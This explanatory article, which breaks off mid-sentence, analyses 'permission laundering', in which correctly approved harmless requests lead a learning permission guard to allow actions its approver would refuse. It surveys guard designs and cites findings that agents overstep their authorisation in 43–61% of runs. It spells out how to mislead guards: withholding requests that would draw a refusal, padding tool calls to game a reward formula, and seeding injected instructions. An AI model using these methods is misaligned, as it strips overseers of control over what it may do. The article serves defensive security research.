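# Permission laundering: how an agent can induce a learning guard to widen what it allows

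## What is permission laundering?

Permission laundering is a threat to AI systems that work under a learning guard. The guard decides which of the system's actions may run without a person's consent, and it updates that decision as requests and approvals come in. The system, or someone steering it, makes a series of harmless requests and gets each one approved, which leads the guard to allow an action that nobody would have approved. Each approval is correct on its own, but the guard derives a wrong rule from them.

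An architects' office keeps its documents in six folders and has an AI assistant that handles mail to fifty outside contacts. A guard that learns from the owner's approvals starts by referring every outgoing attachment to her. The assistant asks to send a floor plan from the Projects folder to a client, a price list from the Sales folder to a supplier, a brochure from the Marketing folder to a newspaper, and a parking map from the Visitors folder to a job applicant. The owner correctly approves all four. The guard forms its rule by keeping whatever the approved requests have in common and ignoring whatever varies. All four were attachments for known outside contacts, but the folder and recipient were different each time, so the guard drops both from the rule and stops referring attachments to the owner. On Friday the assistant mails the payroll sheet from the Staff folder to the supplier,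 which the owner would have refused if the guard had asked her.

The assistant is an *agent*, an AI system that acts through tools such as files, shells, mail or payments. A *guard* is the component that allows, refuses or refers each action before it runs, and a *learning guard* is one whose rule changes with the requests, approvals or outcomes it has seen. The *approver* is the person or trusted process whose decisions the guard tries to predict, in this case the owner. The guard's *allowance* is the set of actions it currently lets through without asking the approver, and a *widening* is any change that adds actions to this set.

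People accept guards that learn because constant questions wear them out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, found that 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read the requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". A guard that predicts the answers spares people most of the questions. To do so, it has to *generalise*, which means using the cases it has seen to decide new ones. A list of past approvals would be of little use in the office, since tomorrow's attachment is rarely the same as today's. But four approved mailings fit many rules, including "any attachment to a known contact" and "any attachment except from the Staff folder". Because the examples fit both, the rule the guard adopts depends on its learning method.

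### Least privilege and the true limit

Computer security has had a standard for how wide an allowance should be since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out principles for protecting stored data in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of *least privilege*, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted in Levchenko, 2017, *CSE 127*).

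The same passage calls for a check on every access and advises scepticism toward any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A learning guard goes further by applying remembered results to actions that no one has ever checked. The passage also explains why the resulting errors last. People soon notice when a mechanism wrongly refuses access, but in normal use they may not notice when it wrongly allows access. The owner will hear about it if the guard blocks a floor plan, but not if the allowance has widened to cover the Staff folder.

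*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the principle of least privilege to agents. An agent should have only the capabilities that its current task and context require, and any wider access should need explicit authorisation. A guard that infers that it should allow more is hard to reconcile with the requirement for explicit authorisation. Excess permissions were common even before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis of cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privilege than they needed.

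Least privilege permits only the actions a task needs. Permission laundering is judged against a slightly looser standard, the *true limit*, which is the set of actions that a fully informed approver would accept. The true limit includes sending the newspaper a second brochure, which no task requires but the owner would not mind. An action inside the allowance but outside the true limit is a *false allow*. *Over-refusal* is when the guard refuses an action inside the true limit.

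In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure errors similar to both of these, judging a guard's decisions against what the task needs. They model a guard as a function that takes a proposed tool call and the calls already run, and returns "allow" or "deny". At each point in a task where the agent could act, they test the guard on calls the agent never made. They weight excess calls, meaning those the task doesn't need, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects funds or a third party. Two of the five guards they tested allowed weighted shares of excess calls within 0.009 of each other, but the agents working under them differed by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks they completed. The completion rate was higher under the guard that allowed the smaller share, so an agent's usefulness doesn't simply depend on how much its guard allows.

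Their method also avoids a practical problem. In daily use, people see only the guard's answers to requests the agent happens to make, so they don't see most of what the guard would allow. An agent that has induced the guard to allow more can wait weeks before using the new permissions.

### The definition

Write L for the true limit and a₁, a₂, … for the agent's requests in order. Each request leaves an entry in a record, consisting of the request aₜ and a label yₜ, which is either "allowed" or "refused". Call the record after t requests Hₜ. The guard is a function g that turns the record into an allowance:

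Pₜ = g(Hₜ)

The agent, or whoever steers it, is a function c that turns the record, along with anything else it has to go on, into the next request:

aₜ₊₁ = c(Hₜ)

Laundering has succeeded by time t if all of the following hold:

- every request so far lay inside the true limit (a₁, …, aₜ ∈ L);
- the allowance contains some action b outside the true limit (b ∈ Pₜ and b ∉ L);
- b was not in the allowance at the start (b ∉ P₀).

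In the office example, P₀ is empty. If we count only folder and recipient, there are 6 × 50 = 300 possible mailings. The owner would object only to the 50 from the Staff folder, so L contains the other 250. After four approvals, the allowance P₄ contains all 300, of which 50 are false allows.

Under this definition, permission laundering succeeds before any harm occurs. The payroll sheet leaves on Friday, but the guard had already failed at the fourth approval, and an auditor who reviewed everything the assistant had done up to then would find nothing to object to. The definition also doesn't specify why c produces the requests it does. The agent may be following a plan, or its training may have rewarded similar choices. Either way, the guard is learning from *selected evidence*, examples it received because the agent chose to request them.

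### Four conditions

The threat arises only if the guard learns, the agent influences the record, the guard generalises, and the result exceeds the true limit. Removing any one of these conditions closes this route to the payroll sheet, though removing some has much greater drawbacks than removing others.

Suppose first that the guard does not learn. The owner writes the rules herself. Attachments from Projects may go to her twenty clients, and everything else comes to her. The guard allows the same 20 mailings on Friday as on Monday, whatever the assistant requests in between. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies standing rules of this kind, which cover whole categories of action. The owner may write a rule that is too wide, but that would be her own error and not a result of the agent's requests.

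Suppose instead that the guard learns from examples the agent cannot influence. The office's software draws mailings at random from the 300 and asks the owner about them as hypothetical questions. One in six involves the Staff folder. The chance that twenty such questions all miss it is (5/6)²⁰, or about 2.6%, and for any guard that takes refusals into account, one refusal is enough to keep the folder in the rule. The assistant's four requests missed the Staff folder because the assistant picked them. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes another way to keep the agent from influencing what the guard learns. A classifier trained beforehand on a synthetic dataset uses the task description to predict which permissions the task needs, and the agent has no contact with the classifier. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who can tamper with the description may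 still obtain wider permissions, but this affects the guard's decision on one task and leaves its rule unchanged.

A guard can also learn without generalising, by remembering exactly what the owner approved. After four approvals, it allows four mailings. *SkillGuard* (2026) treats approvals for a session in roughly this way. The user's consent stops repeated prompts for the same capability under the same constraints, but it does not expand the set of accessible resources. This leaves more work for the approver. In the office, the owner would still have to review each of the 246 acceptable mailings the first time it came up.

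Suppose the office protects the true limit by putting the Staff folder beyond the reach of any learning. The same four approvals now widen the allowance to 250 mailings, all of which the owner would accept, and the guard has done what she installed it to do. An upper bound that no learning can raise is a *fixed ceiling*. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* includes one for each role in an organisation, so that even a manipulated classifier can grant no more than the role permits. But the right ceiling is hard to set. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), a test of the same three-layer architecture, observes that role ceilings cannot distinguish between tasks within a role. A ceiling that is right for one task will therefore often be too high for another, where it limits the damage but does not remove the threat.

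### Two sources of labels

In the office, the owner supplies the labels. As long as she is well informed, yₜ is "allowed" exactly when aₜ ∈ L, so every entry in the record gives correct information about the limit. Once the guard stops referring attachments to her, she no longer labels them. Some guards keep learning from their own past allowances. Then yₜ is "allowed" whenever aₜ ∈ Pₜ₋₁, which gives information about the guard's current rule but not about L.

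The difference matters most after the first false allow. A guard that learns only from the owner's decisions learns nothing from the Friday mailing, unless she finds the mail and objects, in which case it learns the right thing. If the guard's own allowances also count, the payroll sheet is recorded as another mailing that went through. That record can then support a further widening, such as from known contacts to strangers, without an approver having taken part at any step.

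In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) built a guard that learns from its own verdicts and measured how far they can be trusted. In the test cases, harmless and harmful actions looked alike on the surface. Storing every verdict as a precedent raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points and could make the guard worse on a whole category of actions. When Yang admitted a verdict only if a second judging model agreed with it, accuracy rose by 13 points, to 84%, and the share of correct precedents rose from 70% to 97%. These figures describe the guard's ordinary errors, because they come from replays of prepared cases in which nobody chose requests to mislead it. Someone who did would presumably do more harm. *SafeCoEvo* (2026), which has agents and guards adapt while in use, treats outside feedback as the main signal and the guard's verdicts as "supporting evidence, not ground truth".

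Approvers also make mistakes, especially those who skim. A careless approval can put a false label into the record and make laundering easier. But laundering does not require such mistakes, and the office case assumes an owner who never answers wrongly.

### Who chooses the requests

The chooser c may be an outsider. An attacker can redirect an agent by planting text in the mail, web pages or documents it reads, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. In one of the banking tasks that Sharma and colleagues use, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which means raising scheduled payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has planted instructions in the notice to redirect scheduled payment 6, a music subscription, to the attacker's account. Both changes are calls to the same tool with different arguments, so a guard that decides by tool name must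 treat them the same way. The attacker in that task makes the malicious request immediately. A launderer would first plant requests for innocent payment changes, wait until the guard had learned that payment changes are fine, and only then name the new account. This requires repeated access to what the agent reads and some idea of how the guard learns.

Alternatively, the agent may have an aim of its own. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* defines its adversary as a compromised or misaligned agent that operates within the permissions it already has, and *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* assumes that a deceptive agent will invent justifications for as many permissions as it can get. Security designs usually start by assuming an adversary, so neither paper is evidence that such agents are common. Such an agent could also launder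 permissions without inventing anything. It could give true reasons for real tasks and influence the guard only by choosing which tasks to bring to it, and when. It also takes part in every exchange with the guard, which few outsiders can do.

The most ordinary case is an agent that training has made keen to finish tasks. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models tasks that each had a sufficient authorised path and a tempting unauthorised shortcut, with no attacker involved. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting data they had no authority to read. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the tasks did not generally force models to overstep. The one model that overstepped in fewer than 10% of runs completed only 27% of its tasks, so it may have overstepped less mainly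 because it did less. Cao and colleagues designed the shortcuts to be tempting, so these rates do not estimate how often models overstep in everyday use.

Studies of tool choice have found similar results. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that failures make this worse. It found that after repeated failures, instructing agents to use the least privilege necessary helps only a little, although labels showing each tool's privilege do reduce the premature use of powerful tools.

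These measurements show that agents use excess access when it is available, but not that they cultivate it, and none of the measurements involved a guard that learns. It is a small inference that agents could also learn to cultivate access. If finishing the task earns reward in training and refusals delay the work, training will favour habits that lead to fewer refusals. One such habit could be collecting a varied set of easy approvals early on, even if neither the agent nor its developer intended it.

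### Neighbouring threats and other uses of the name

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on learning systems partly by what the attacker controls. An agent that opens the guard's configuration file and adds the Staff folder controls the model or its code. An agent that forges the owner's approval controls the labels. A launderer controls only some of the examples, and only by making real requests that then receive honest labels. This makes laundering a close relative of clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker cannot set the labels. An office can therefore still lose the payroll sheet even if it locks the settings file and authenticates every approval.

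Permissions also accumulate without anyone planning it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, uses "privilege drift" for a permission that someone granted for one purpose and silently broadens to cover another. The few systems it found that handle permissions directly can grant and check them, but almost none can revoke them or let them expire. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes "capability creep", in which an agent gathers more access over a chain of calls than any single task requires, even though each call is authorised. The excess access comes from the combination of calls, and the guard's rule may never change.

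The line between laundering and plain accumulation is blurred. If the office's ordinary business had happened to produce the same four mailings, the guard would have made the same mistake and the record would look identical. But ordinary business would sooner or later have involved the Staff folder while the guard was still referring attachments to the owner, who would have refused. A launderer deliberately avoids that folder until the guard has stopped referring attachments.

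The name is not settled. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "permission laundering" for private data that passes into a wider scope. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) uses "approval laundering" for a mismatch between what a person approved and what actually ran. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) uses "authorization laundering" for false authority in an agent's memory. None of these senses requires the guard to learn anything.

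## Which guards learn from what an agent does?

A guard that never learns is immune to permission laundering. Designers make guards learn anyway because asking a person every time and writing all the rules in advance both work badly.

### Why designers make guards learn

An agent needs far more permissions than a phone app does. An app uses a handful, such as location and camera, and the phone can ask about each when the app first needs it. An agent may need the user's name, birth date, passport and card details just to book a flight, and nobody can list in advance what its next task will need. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that agents therefore need a system that makes most of these decisions for the user. Commercial agents already tend to offer an AI guardrail as the only alternative to constant requests, according to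 *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems that also examined five commercial agents. Users can't always control that guardrail.

Rules that users write in advance reduce how often they are asked for approval, but don't improve their decisions when they are asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 148 actions that overstepped the agent's authority ran under such rules. Only 15 ran automatically, and participants approved the other 133 after their rules referred the decision to them. The rules blocked less overreach than letting people decide on actions as they came up. Part of the difficulty was that actions in the same category sometimes needed different decisions.

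Fixed rules also miss context. Yang tested 170 hand-written security rules on 189 realistic actions that differed from the ones the rules were written for. The rules gave the right verdict 48.1% of the time, compared with 95.4% on more familiar actions. Yang then wrote extra rules for these kinds of threat, which raised accuracy to 56% but made no difference for database queries, software packages or monitoring tools. A command that reads a stored password to fix a fault can have exactly the same text as one that steals it, so no rule based on the text can distinguish them. Strong language models that judged each action in context were right about 84% to 85% of the time.

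But those models had learned nothing from the agent's requests. A guard can read context without learning, so the need for context is not in itself a reason to learn. A better reason is that people differ. Participants in Wu and colleagues' data split almost evenly over whether to share account credentials or employment details. Even a guard with excellent judgement can't know what a particular user would choose without some information about that user. Learning can also save money, since a learned rule can decide a case without a call to an expensive model.

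### Learning from the user's answers

Researchers built permission predictors for phones, smart homes and voice assistants before they built them for agents. These predictors used earlier choices to guess whether a user would grant a new request. According to Wu and colleagues, they could handle only a small number of known data types, about 15 in notable studies of voice assistants, and needed retraining to handle more. This limited the damage from a bad generalisation, because a predictor couldn't extend the user's consent to a data type it hadn't been trained on.

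Learning can widen what the guard built by Wu and colleagues allows, because the guard makes predictions even for data types it has never seen. It observes the user's query, the type of data requested, the tool requesting it and the user's decision, along with some facts about the user, such as age range and attitude to privacy. The user supplies all the labels in their own history. Without writing down any rules, the guard puts the user's past decisions into the prompt of a language model, which predicts the answer to the next request. A second model, similar to those that recommend films or products, finds people who decided similarly and adds their likely answer to the prompt.

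To test it, the researchers asked participants about imagined requests in eight areas of life, including travel, health and finance. They kept only the firm answers, "always share" and "never share", which left 7,563 decisions from 181 people. The guard predicted 85.1% of them correctly. With no history of the user's decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time. A guard that allowed every request would have scored 69.3%, because participants had allowed 5,244 of them. A history of one to four queries improved accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

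Overall accuracy counts wrongly allowing a request the same as wrongly refusing one. Of the 2,319 requests that users refused, the guard would have allowed 15.2%, or about 350. It would also have refused about 780 requests that users allowed. When the guard answered only if it was highly confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests, so users would have had to decide the rest themselves.

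Laundering depends on a guard generalising from what a user allows in one area to what they would allow in another, and one participant's results may show something close to this. The participant was generally willing to share data about smart home devices, travel and health, but tended to refuse for social matters, finance and shopping. The guard correctly predicted only 49.0% of their decisions. Wu and colleagues suspect that a history drawn mostly from the permissive areas raised the guard's predictions in the strict ones, and vice versa. This is a guess about one person, and the researchers chose the questions. In daily use, the history would consist of whatever the agent and its tools had asked for, so an agent that wanted bank details could start with many requests about music and lighting.

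The labels can be wrong too. When the simulated assistant asked for data that a task didn't need, and participants mistakenly thought the task needed it, they shared the data 78.2% of the time. A fully informed approver would have refused at least some of the requests that participants approved, so those requests lie outside the true limit.

Wu and colleagues assume that outside tools may be malicious, but that the agent's model only makes mistakes. They place the guard where the model can't access it directly. This protects the guard's code, but the agent's requests still shape the history. In Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, a software executive warns of "permission drift through prompt injection", in which planted instructions gradually change what such a guard classifies as necessary. The attack is plausible, but he reports no test of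 it.

### Learning from a record that nobody has labelled

Organisations have long had another source of examples in their access logs, which record who used which file or service. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (Xu and Stoller, 2014) presents an algorithm that combines a log with attributes of the people and resources, such as a person's department or a file's type, to look for general rules that account for the recorded accesses. Deriving rules this way is called policy mining, and it saves an organisation from writing every rule by hand.

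Mining rules from logs has a known weakness: logs are sparse, containing only a small fraction of the requests people could make. Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin showed in *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (2018) that existing methods then accept rules that are too permissive. Suppose the architects' office has a log that contains only the four approved mailings. The rule "any attachment to any known contact" fits all four, so its success rate on the log is 100%. But the rule allows 300 mailings, and the success rate takes no account of the 296 that have never come up. Cotrini and colleagues proposed a different measure, reliability, to expose such rules.

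*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach for agents. Its guard learns during a staging period, in which people use the agent normally while a monitor records each tool call's input, length and time of day, and the order in which the agent used its tools. Nobody labels the calls. The paper assumes that nothing harmful happens during staging, so every recorded call counts as an example of acceptable behaviour. Administrators can remove rare inputs by hand or set a minimum frequency, which is a simple *evidence threshold*, the support a learned rule needs before it may decide real cases.

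The guard groups similar calls to each tool. From each group, it derives a general pattern for text inputs, based on their shared beginnings, endings and structure, and permitted ranges for numbers such as input length. It also builds a graph of which tool followed which. After staging, a call has to match a pattern, fall within the ranges and follow a path in the graph. Later requests don't change these rules unless the operator updates them, which the design allows from time to time. The agent's chance to widen what the guard allows therefore comes during staging and before each update.

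Abaev and colleagues ran into the sparse-log problem. With 10 recorded inputs, the pattern for a file-writing tool matched any text, presumably because a few varied inputs have too little in common to yield a useful pattern. The pattern was much tighter with 60 inputs. Even a policy learned from more data can allow more than it appears to. The researchers describe one example policy as restricting a file-reading tool to text files in two folders, but the printed pattern has a third option that accepts any path without spaces. An agent under that policy could also read a text file from the Staff folder.

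In tests on a research assistant and an IT support agent, each with 60 recorded inputs, the guard stopped 18 of 20 misleading inputs and wrongly refused 8 of 80 harmless ones. The published examples of misleading inputs include malformed mail addresses and instructions to list every user on a network, which look very different from normal use. A launderer would aim for a harmful action that resembles the recorded ones, and the tests give little evidence of how the guard would handle that.

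### Learning from a score

Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, have their guard decide which tools the agent may see during a session. The guard classifies the user's first message as one of six types of task, such as summarising a document or sending an email. It combines the type with the user's trust level and selects some of 17 tools. No approver labels these selections. The guard learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it adjusts its selections to obtain a higher score:

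R = U − 0.3 × (1 − E) − 5 × B

Here U is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, E is the share of the visible tools that the agent used, and B is the number of calls that a separate safety check blocked. One blocked call lowers the score by as much as five successful tasks raise it. Unused tools also lower the score, by 0.27 if the guard shows ten tools and the agent uses one, and by nothing if the guard shows only the tool that the agent uses.

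The formula gives the agent a way to influence what the guard learns. Suppose the agent makes one harmless call to each of the ten tools, although the task needs only one. E is then 1, and the penalty for showing ten tools disappears. Training on such sessions wouldn't teach the guard to show fewer. Sidik and Rokach don't test this, and the agent would have to make pointless calls, but no call would look dangerous. The design limits the damage by applying some restrictions after the learned choice. The shell, which runs commands on the computer, is available only at high trust levels. No score can make the tools for starting further agents available, so that restriction is a fixed ceiling.

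In practice, training narrowed what the guard allowed, and both trained versions ended up offering only a memory-search tool for every type of task. Sidik and Rokach attribute this to training in a simulation, where the agent always used a fixed share of whatever tools it had. Their system now detects this failure and falls back on hand-written rules. The agent could influence this guard by design, because the guard is meant to train on records of real sessions, but the researchers haven't yet shown this happening.

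Their safety check is a small example of how one-sided evidence can distort a guard. One part of it is a language model trained on 273 calls, about 95% of them labelled "block". In a run of 500 tasks, it refused about 22 harmless file writes, which the researchers attribute to the imbalance. Laundering relies on the opposite imbalance, a long series of approvals with no refusals.

### Learning from the guard's own verdicts

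Yang's guard observes each proposed action, including the tool, the full command and its settings. It learns from the verdicts of a language model that acts as judge, and stores each verdict in one of two forms. If the danger lies in a recognisable piece of text, such as a command that erases a disk, the verdict becomes a written rule that decides later cases without the judge. If the danger depends on the action's purpose or destination, the verdict becomes a *precedent*, a stored case that the guard shows to the judge when a similar action comes up.

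The written rules that the guard learns this way are meant to catch threats, so they narrow what it allows, but precedents can also widen it. Yang points out that if the memory records a data theft as harmless, that record can reverse the verdict on a similar action later. The effect depends on whether the kind of action is familiar. If it is, the written rules decide first and the judge can only make their verdict stricter, so a bad precedent can at worst stop the judge from objecting to something the rules already allow. If the kind of action is unfamiliar, the judge decides, and a bad precedent can lead it to allow actions that the written rules would have stopped.

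The gain in accuracy rose from about 2 percentage points to 13 when a second judge had to agree before the guard stored a verdict. Without the second judge, accuracy on actions involving monitoring tools fell from 81% to 78%, because the guard was retrieving its own past mistakes. The agreement requirement discarded 38% of the possible precedents. The verdicts that the second judge agreed with helped more than precedents with the correct labels, which added 8 points. The test had only 98 actions, so that difference is about five cases and may be due to chance.

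A second judge helps only when the first makes mistakes that the second does not. Both judges in this test were models from the same developer, so they probably share some mistakes. Even perfect judges would not stop laundering. All four approvals in the office were correct, so a second judge would have confirmed each one.

### Learning from how a task turned out

In *SafeCoEvo*, the model that performs the tasks stays fixed while the safety system around it changes. After each task, another language model reads the record of what the agent did, along with feedback on whether the result was safe and the task complete, and writes general lessons for later tasks. Lessons about authorisation go in a separate file. One example in the paper is to check, before sending any message, that the recipient comes from the user's request and not from a document the agent has read. At longer intervals,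 the researchers also retrain the guard's model on the accumulated feedback, with the heaviest penalty for calling an unsafe action safe.

These lessons can widen what the agent does. If later evidence shows that a blocked action was harmless and authorised, a lesson may record the conditions under which the action is appropriate. To limit this, the design prohibits lessons in getting around the guard, and the agent's instructions state that stored lessons "do not grant new authorization". But these restrictions are instructions to language models, which may not follow them, so they are weaker than a fixed ceiling enforced by separate software.

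Over a series of 1,024 test tasks, 14.0% ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 24.1% under the strongest competing method that also learns. On 200 new tasks that involved attacks, the lessons cut unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero. On 100 new tasks from a general safety benchmark, the rate was 23% with the learned lessons and 17% without them. Retraining the guard's model on the full series brought the rate back to 17%. A difference of six tasks is weak evidence of harm, but it suggests that lessons useful in one setting can fail in another.

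The labels in these tests came from the benchmarks' evaluators, which assess the outcome of every task. An office has no such evaluator, so the feedback would have to come from the owner when she happens to notice a mistake.

### Which designs meet the four conditions

The table below applies the four conditions for permission laundering to these designs, based on how they work. None of these papers reports that anyone has laundered permissions through its guard, and a design that meets all four conditions may still be hard to exploit. The column on the agent's influence describes each design in normal use, because most of the tests used prepared questions or tasks. The last column shows whether learning could lead the guard to start allowing actions that a fully informed approver would refuse.

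The designs also differ in how easily people could correct a mistake. Abaev and colleagues produce written policies that an administrator can read and edit, but Wu and colleagues' predictor has no written rule to inspect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that few research systems let users edit or revoke permissions they have already granted.

| Design | Source of the labels | Does the guard learn? | Does the agent influence the record? | Does the guard generalise? | Can the result exceed the true limit? |
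|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The user's decisions, plus those of similar users | Yes | Yes, through the data it requests | Yes, even to new types of data | Yes |
| Abaev and colleagues | None; all staging activity counts as acceptable | Yes, during staging and updates | Yes, through its calls in those periods | Yes, through patterns and ranges | Yes |
| Sidik and Rokach | A score for success, unused tools and blocked calls | Yes | Yes, once training uses real sessions | Yes, to all tasks of the same type | Yes, except for tools under a fixed ceiling |
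| Yang | A language model, with a second one as a check | Yes | Yes, through the actions it proposes | Yes, to similar actions | Yes, but only within the written rules when those decide first |
| *SafeCoEvo* | Feedback after each task | Yes | Yes, through what it does in each task | Yes, through general lessons | Yes, if the models fail to follow their instructions |

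## How can correctly approved requests teach a guard too wide a rule?

Correct approvals can mislead a guard because it has to guess about actions the agent has never requested. An agent that chooses its requests determines which actions the guard has to guess about.

### A worked example with two features

A developer has an agent that works with files on her computer. Her guard describes each action by whether it takes place inside the project folder and whether it touches secrets such as passwords. She would accept an action only if it is inside the folder and touches no secrets. When she installed the guard, she entered one example of an action she would refuse. The agent then made 40 requests, and she correctly approved them all.

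| Type of action | Inside the true limit? | Share of ordinary requests | Guard's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, no secrets | Yes | 85% | 40 approvals |
| Inside, secrets | No | 5% | Nothing |
| Outside, no secrets | No | 5% | Nothing |
| Outside, secrets | No | 5% | 1 refusal |

A rule either allows or refuses each of the four types, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Four of them fit the record:

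- allow actions that are inside and touch no secrets;
- allow all actions inside;
- allow all actions that touch no secrets;
- allow all actions that are inside or touch no secrets.

The guard adopts the shortest rule that fits the approved requests. "Inside" and "no secrets" are each shorter than the true limit, which requires both. If the guard considers location first, it adopts "inside", and the agent can read the passwords in the project folder without asking.

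Two more refusals would force the guard to adopt the right rule. Refusing an inside action that touches secrets would rule out "inside", and refusing an outside action that touches no secrets would rule out "no secrets". Either refusal would also rule out "inside or no secrets", so after both, only the true limit would remain. After just one, the guard would still have the wrong rule. For example, if the developer refused only the action that touches secrets inside the folder, the guard would switch to "no secrets" and let the agent work in every other folder on the computer, as long as it touched no secrets.

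In ordinary work, both refusals would turn up fairly soon. If each type makes up 5% of requests, the chance that n requests include both is

1 − 2 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.90ⁿ

Here 0.95ⁿ is the chance that one particular type never appears, and the last term corrects for double-counting the cases where both types are missing. The result is about 91% for 60 requests but only about 40% for 20, so a guard that starts making its own decisions that early will probably have a wrong rule even if the agent did nothing to mislead it. The error also tends to last, because a guard that has adopted "inside" no longer asks the developer about inside actions.

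An agent that never requests either type keeps the probability at zero, whether it makes 60 requests or 6,000. This is selection by omission, in which the agent misleads the guard through the requests it leaves out. More approvals of the same kind don't help the guard, because all four rules already fit them. The guard would have to get the missing refusals another way, such as by asking questions it composes itself.

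### How different learners fill the gaps

The developer's guard uses *rule induction*: it searches for short rules that fit the record. To be useful, these rules must also cover requests that are not in the record. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* adapts an algorithm that discarded any rule granting more than the known permissions. The adapted version has to accept some of these rules to work with sparse logs.

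*Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) gives an example in which most French employees of a company have used a permission, but no French technician has ever requested it. The log contains approvals for 75% of the possible requests under the rule "all French employees" and 67% of those under "all engineers". The French rule therefore scores higher on standard measures, although the log contains no evidence about French technicians. Holding back part of the log as a test doesn't expose the mistake, because French technicians are missing from that part too. The developer would have the same problem, because "inside" would get every case right in whatever part of the record she held back.

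The reliability measure described earlier can expose such rules because it scores each rule by its worst-supported part, ignoring parts below a minimum size. "All French employees" scores 0 and "all engineers" scores 0.5. "Inside" would also score 0, since the record has no approvals for secrets inside the folder. In tests on real logs, an algorithm built on this measure usually allowed over 80% of acceptable requests and almost no others. Two rival algorithms allowed more than 10% of the requests they should have refused. When tuned to avoid this, they allowed less than 40% of the acceptable ones.

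A *nearest-neighbour* guard stores past cases and gives a new action the label of the most similar ones. Suppose it counts how many features differ and takes a vote among the three closest cases. An inside action that touches secrets differs by one feature from each of the 40 approvals, and also by one from the refusal. At least two of any three cases are approvals, so the guard allows it. It likewise allows outside actions that touch no secrets, so it allows more than the rule "inside" does. Repeated approvals also matter more here than under the shortest rule, where 40 identical approvals count no more than one. If the developer refused one inside action that touches secrets, two approvals would usually still outvote that refusal the next time.

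A *linear classifier* gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present and allows the action if the total passes a threshold. In the developer's record, location and secrets have always changed together, so nothing in the record justifies giving one more weight than the other. A support vector machine places the boundary as far as possible from both groups of examples, and the two unseen types would fall exactly on that boundary. Logistic regression, which turns the total into a probability, favours the more common label. If large weights were penalised only slightly, it would estimate the chance of approval for either unseen type at √40 / (1 + √40), or about 86%.

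Some guards put past decisions into a language model's prompt, as Wu and colleagues' permission predictor does. Language models tend to follow the simpler rule when the examples in a prompt fit more than one. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 labelled strings of five to seven bits. When the labels fitted both a simple rule (copy the first bit) and a more complex one (take the majority of three bits), GPT-4 followed the simple rule on new strings where the two gave different answers. When the labels fitted only the complex rule, its answers agreed more with that rule.

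Deora and colleagues trained small models on sequences of symbols and used probability theory to explain why the models preferred simpler rules. When a simple and a complex rule fit the examples equally well, only a penalty for complexity separates them, and that penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. If a guard's model works similarly, further approvals of the same type strengthen its preference for the simple rule. But small models trained only on complex sequences did not show this preference.

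A language model may also be biased towards some features over others. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 models saw 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. When the two features were a review's mood and its length, for instance, the models strongly favoured mood. The researchers then tried to steer one model towards the less natural feature. Without intervention, it followed that feature in 30.5% of the cases where the two disagreed. Adding examples that fitted only the intended feature raised this to 51.6%, and a written instruction raised it to 54.7%. So the two refusals that are enough to show a rule-induction guard which rule is intended might not be enough for a language model. These models are old, and newer ones may follow instructions better. The bias could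 also help the developer, since a model may already treat passwords as sensitive before it has seen any refusal.

A written statement can at least supply information that the examples lack. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) addresses the same problem, where a few labelled examples fit both the intended rule and a misleading one. Its method turns a plain-language description of the difference into an additional training objective, so the model doesn't depend on the examples alone.

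### Clean-label poisoning

Researchers studied deception with correct labels before anyone built learning guards for agents. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the attacker wants an image classifier to mistake one particular picture of a fish for a dog. The attacker takes a picture b of a dog and looks for a slightly altered picture x that minimises

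‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

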